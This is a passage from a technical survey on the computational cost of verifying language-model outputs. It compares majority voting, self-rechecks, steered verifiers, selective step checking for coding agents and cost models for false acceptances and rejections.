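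Gupta and colleagues made the closest comparison for step-by-step checking. Their system answered 35% of the science questions and got 87.6% of those right. Sampling eight solutions and answering only when all eight agreed took about the same number of written tokens. This method also answered 35% of the questions and got 82.9% of those right. The 4.8-point difference has an uncertainty range of −8.2 to 18.5 points, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better. Sampling thirty solutions used 1.57 times as many total tokens as the system, answered 41% of the questions and got 92.7% of those right.

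Some of the system's computation did not lead to any checking. In a separate diagnostic run with a weaker setup, 67 of the 88 problems that finished never reached a judge, mostly because the model failed to rewrite the solution in the required form. On easy MATH problems, where the solver was already right at least 93% of the time, the system raised precision by at most 5 points and left 13% to 27% of the problems unanswered.

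Voting works only when a program can match the answers. This is easy for multiple-choice letters and numbers, but two valid proofs or two working patches rarely look the same.

### Rechecking inside a solution

Reasoning models also use computation to check their own work while solving a problem. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label the steps in solutions to competition problems. In Qwen3-8B's solutions, 85% to 95% of rechecks only confirmed the earlier result. The model also reflected most often when solving MATH problems, which were easier than the AIME ones, so its checks weren't concentrated on the harder problems.

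Long and colleagues tested the value of these rechecks by interrupting them. When a small classifier detected that a model was starting a recheck, the system inserted a sentence telling the model to move on. In a selective version, the system first looked up the 30 most similar rechecks in a collection of 10,000 earlier ones, and interrupted only if more than 80% of the 30 had been unnecessary. The table shows average changes across five problem sets.

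| Model | Length, all rechecks interrupted | Accuracy | Length, selective | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −11.4% | −1.4 points | −8.6% | +0.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −11.0% | −2.5 points | −7.8% | −0.9 points |
| QwQ-32B | −12.7% | −1.7 points | −8.9% | +0.6 points |

Interrupting every recheck lowered accuracy for all three models, so the few rechecks that found errors mattered. The selective version avoided most of that loss, though its small gains could be due to chance. It saved at most 16.8%. Long and colleagues credit it with savings of up to 20.3%, but in their detailed results that figure is for interrupting every recheck.

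The share of rechecks that find or correct an error also varies with the material. It was about 30% in the collection of earlier rechecks, several times the share in the Qwen3-8B solutions on some problem sets.

### Repeating a check or improving it

Repeating the same check can make a verifier more accurate, but it takes a lot of computation. Zhou and colleagues developed VerifySteer, a method based on steering a verifier's internal state towards or away from strictness, and compared it with majority votes among repeated checks. Each cell gives the score out of 100, followed in brackets by the computation per solution in trillions of operations.

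| Verifier and benchmark | One check | Majority vote | One check with VerifySteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ProcessBench | 25.1 (3.2) | 26.0 (12.7), four checks | 29.7 (3.5) |
| Qwen3-8B, ProcessBench | 69.9 (21.3) | 72.2 (84.1), four checks | 72.3 (21.2) |
| Qwen3-8B with thinking, Hard2Verify | 29.1 (69.6) | 31.2 (545.2), eight checks | 33.4 (77.7) |

VerifySteer used about a quarter as much computation as the votes of four and a seventh as much as the vote of eight, mostly because each vote runs several checks. It used about as much computation as a single ordinary check but was more accurate. It needs access to the model's internal state and about 11,000 labelled examples to set up.

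Repeated checks add little when they keep making the same mistake. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding judges can even increase wrong acceptances. If each judge accepts a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority of five independent judges will accept it 68% of the time.

### Checking only where it matters

A coding agent may take dozens of steps on one task, so checking every step takes a lot of computation. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score each action an agent proposes. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives, and the small model picks the best. The small model reads the proposed actions rather than re-deriving them, but the results in the table, for the agent model MiniMax-M2.7 on SWE-bench Verified, show how much the choice of steps matters.

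| Method | Steps with alternatives compared | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00× |
| The agent's own model compares actions at every step | 100% | 75.3% | 3.35× |
| The small model compares actions when the first scores low | 3.4% | 77.2% | 1.09× |

The gain of 1.7 points is not much larger than the variation between runs, and the cost figures exclude the small model, which ran locally. The saving over checking every step is much clearer. In an earlier trial, checking only the final steps of a task gave a solve rate of 76.6% at 1.29 times the cost, and checking at regular intervals helped less. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) reports a similar result in mathematics, where choosing which intermediate steps to check cut verifier calls from 64 to 54 and raised accuracy from 45.0% to 51.8%.

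#### Read first, recompute when uncertain

Another way to save computation is to read every solution and recompute only the doubtful ones. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, show that the best rule of this kind has two thresholds. Suppose recomputing costs 1 cent and is always right, accepting a wrong solution costs 20 cents, and rejecting a correct one costs 4 cents. If the checker estimates from reading that a solution is correct with probability *p*, accepting it costs 20(1 − *p*) cents on average and rejecting it costs 4*p* cents. Accepting is cheapest when *p* is above 0.95, rejecting when it is below 0.25, and recomputing in between. If accepting a wrong solution cost $2 instead, the upper threshold would rise to 0.995.

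The rule saves the most computation when the reader's probabilities are accurate and usually close to 0 or 1. On small Sudoku puzzles, Kiyani and colleagues solved 44.2% by running a compute-intensive check on every move, an average of 5.32 checks per puzzle. Their selective method solved 43.1% with 2.87 of these checks, and the lighter check alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest MATH problems, where the lighter check's scores were less decisive, the selective method used 2 compute-intensive checks per problem instead of 2.8, but accuracy fell from 63.5% to 60%.

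Having a cheap judge pass only uncertain cases to a more expensive one saves little if the cheap judge is barely better than chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes one system that cut the cost of judging by 70% to 80% this way, and another whose cheap judge was so weak that it had to pass on at least 92% of its cases.

A reader can also be confidently wrong. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of a small solver's wrong answers to hard MATH problems. In another experiment, the error rate estimated from the verifier's verdicts stayed near 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. Kiyani and colleagues' method guards against this by also sending a few randomly chosen confident cases to the more resource-intensive check.

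#### Tools for suitable tasks

A system can also save computation by calling tools only where they can resolve a question about the answers. Findeis and colleagues' judge does this by first assessing which tools suit the answers. Kawada and Kellis show how much the work of checking can vary within science. To check the reverse complement of a DNA sequence (the sequence read backwards, with each letter replaced by its partner), a verifier can compare one position at a time. In physics, a verifier can quickly rule out an answer that has a wrong sign or violates a conservation law. But models that checked answers about networks of electrical resistors often failed to reconstruct the network, and so made errors even when they worked at length.

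### What a false rejection costs

When a verifier rejects a correct solution, the system pays for another solution and another check. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) calculates the expected cost of an accepted answer by dividing the cost of one attempt by the chance that the verifier accepts it. In the notation used earlier, with *t* and *f* describing the combined verdict of all *V* checks, this is

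$$\text{cost per accepted answer} = \frac{c_s + V c_v}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f}$$

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, checking a solution takes twice as much computation as producing it, and the verifier accepts 10% of incorrect solutions. If the verifier also accepts 90% of correct solutions, each accepted answer takes as much computation, on average, as producing 5.2 solutions. If it accepts only 50% of correct solutions, that figure rises to 8.8, and the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 93% to 88%.

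Strong verifiers can be costly in this way too. In Rajput and colleagues' hard MATH test, GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5% of the wrong answers, but it rejected 46% of all answers when 39% were wrong. So it also rejected about 15% of the correct answers, and each rejection sent the problem to a more expensive model for a new answer.

If a solution has to pass several checks, stopping at the first rejection saves computation without changing the verdict. With three independent checks that each catch 90% of errors, a wrong solution needs 1.11 checks on average instead of 3.

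Sampling more solutions doesn't help when the verifier is broken. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that language models had written to check agents' work. Between 88% and 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every candidate for a task, right or wrong. A system that kept sampling until one of these programs accepted something would never stop. When a verifier rejects every candidate, inspecting it is worthwhile before generating more solutions.

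More attempts also raise the chance of accepting a wrong answer. If a solver can't solve a problem and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong solutions, the chance of accepting one is 27% after three attempts and 65% after ten. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that when wrong acceptances are penalized, the best number of attempts on programming problems is often below ten.

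### When an expensive check is worth its price

A check that takes a lot of computation can be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does enough damage. Suppose again that the solver is right 60% of the time. A reader uses 2% as much computation as the solver, while a re-deriving verifier uses twice as much as the solver. Both accept 90% of correct solutions, but the reader accepts 40% of wrong ones and the re-deriver accepts 10%.

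| Verifier | Cost per accepted answer, in solutions | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap reader | 1.5 | 23% |
| Re-deriver | 5.2 | 7% |

The re-deriver needs computation equal to 3.7 more solutions per accepted answer than the reader, and it prevents 16 wrong acceptances in every 100. It is therefore worth using when preventing one wrong acceptance is worth more than the computation for about 23 solutions. At 2 cents per solution, that is about 47 cents, far less than a faulty patch in a payment system would probably cost. For a practice quiz that students can easily retake, the reader may be good enough.

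This calculation only compares the two verifiers. Where answers can be matched, voting may reach the same precision with less computation, and on an easy problem set there may be too few wrong answers to justify any check. The case for re-derivation is stronger for proofs and software, where there is often no answer to vote on and one undetected error can do serious damage. The developers interviewed about formal verification similarly recommended it for critical or heavily used components and cheaper methods for the rest.
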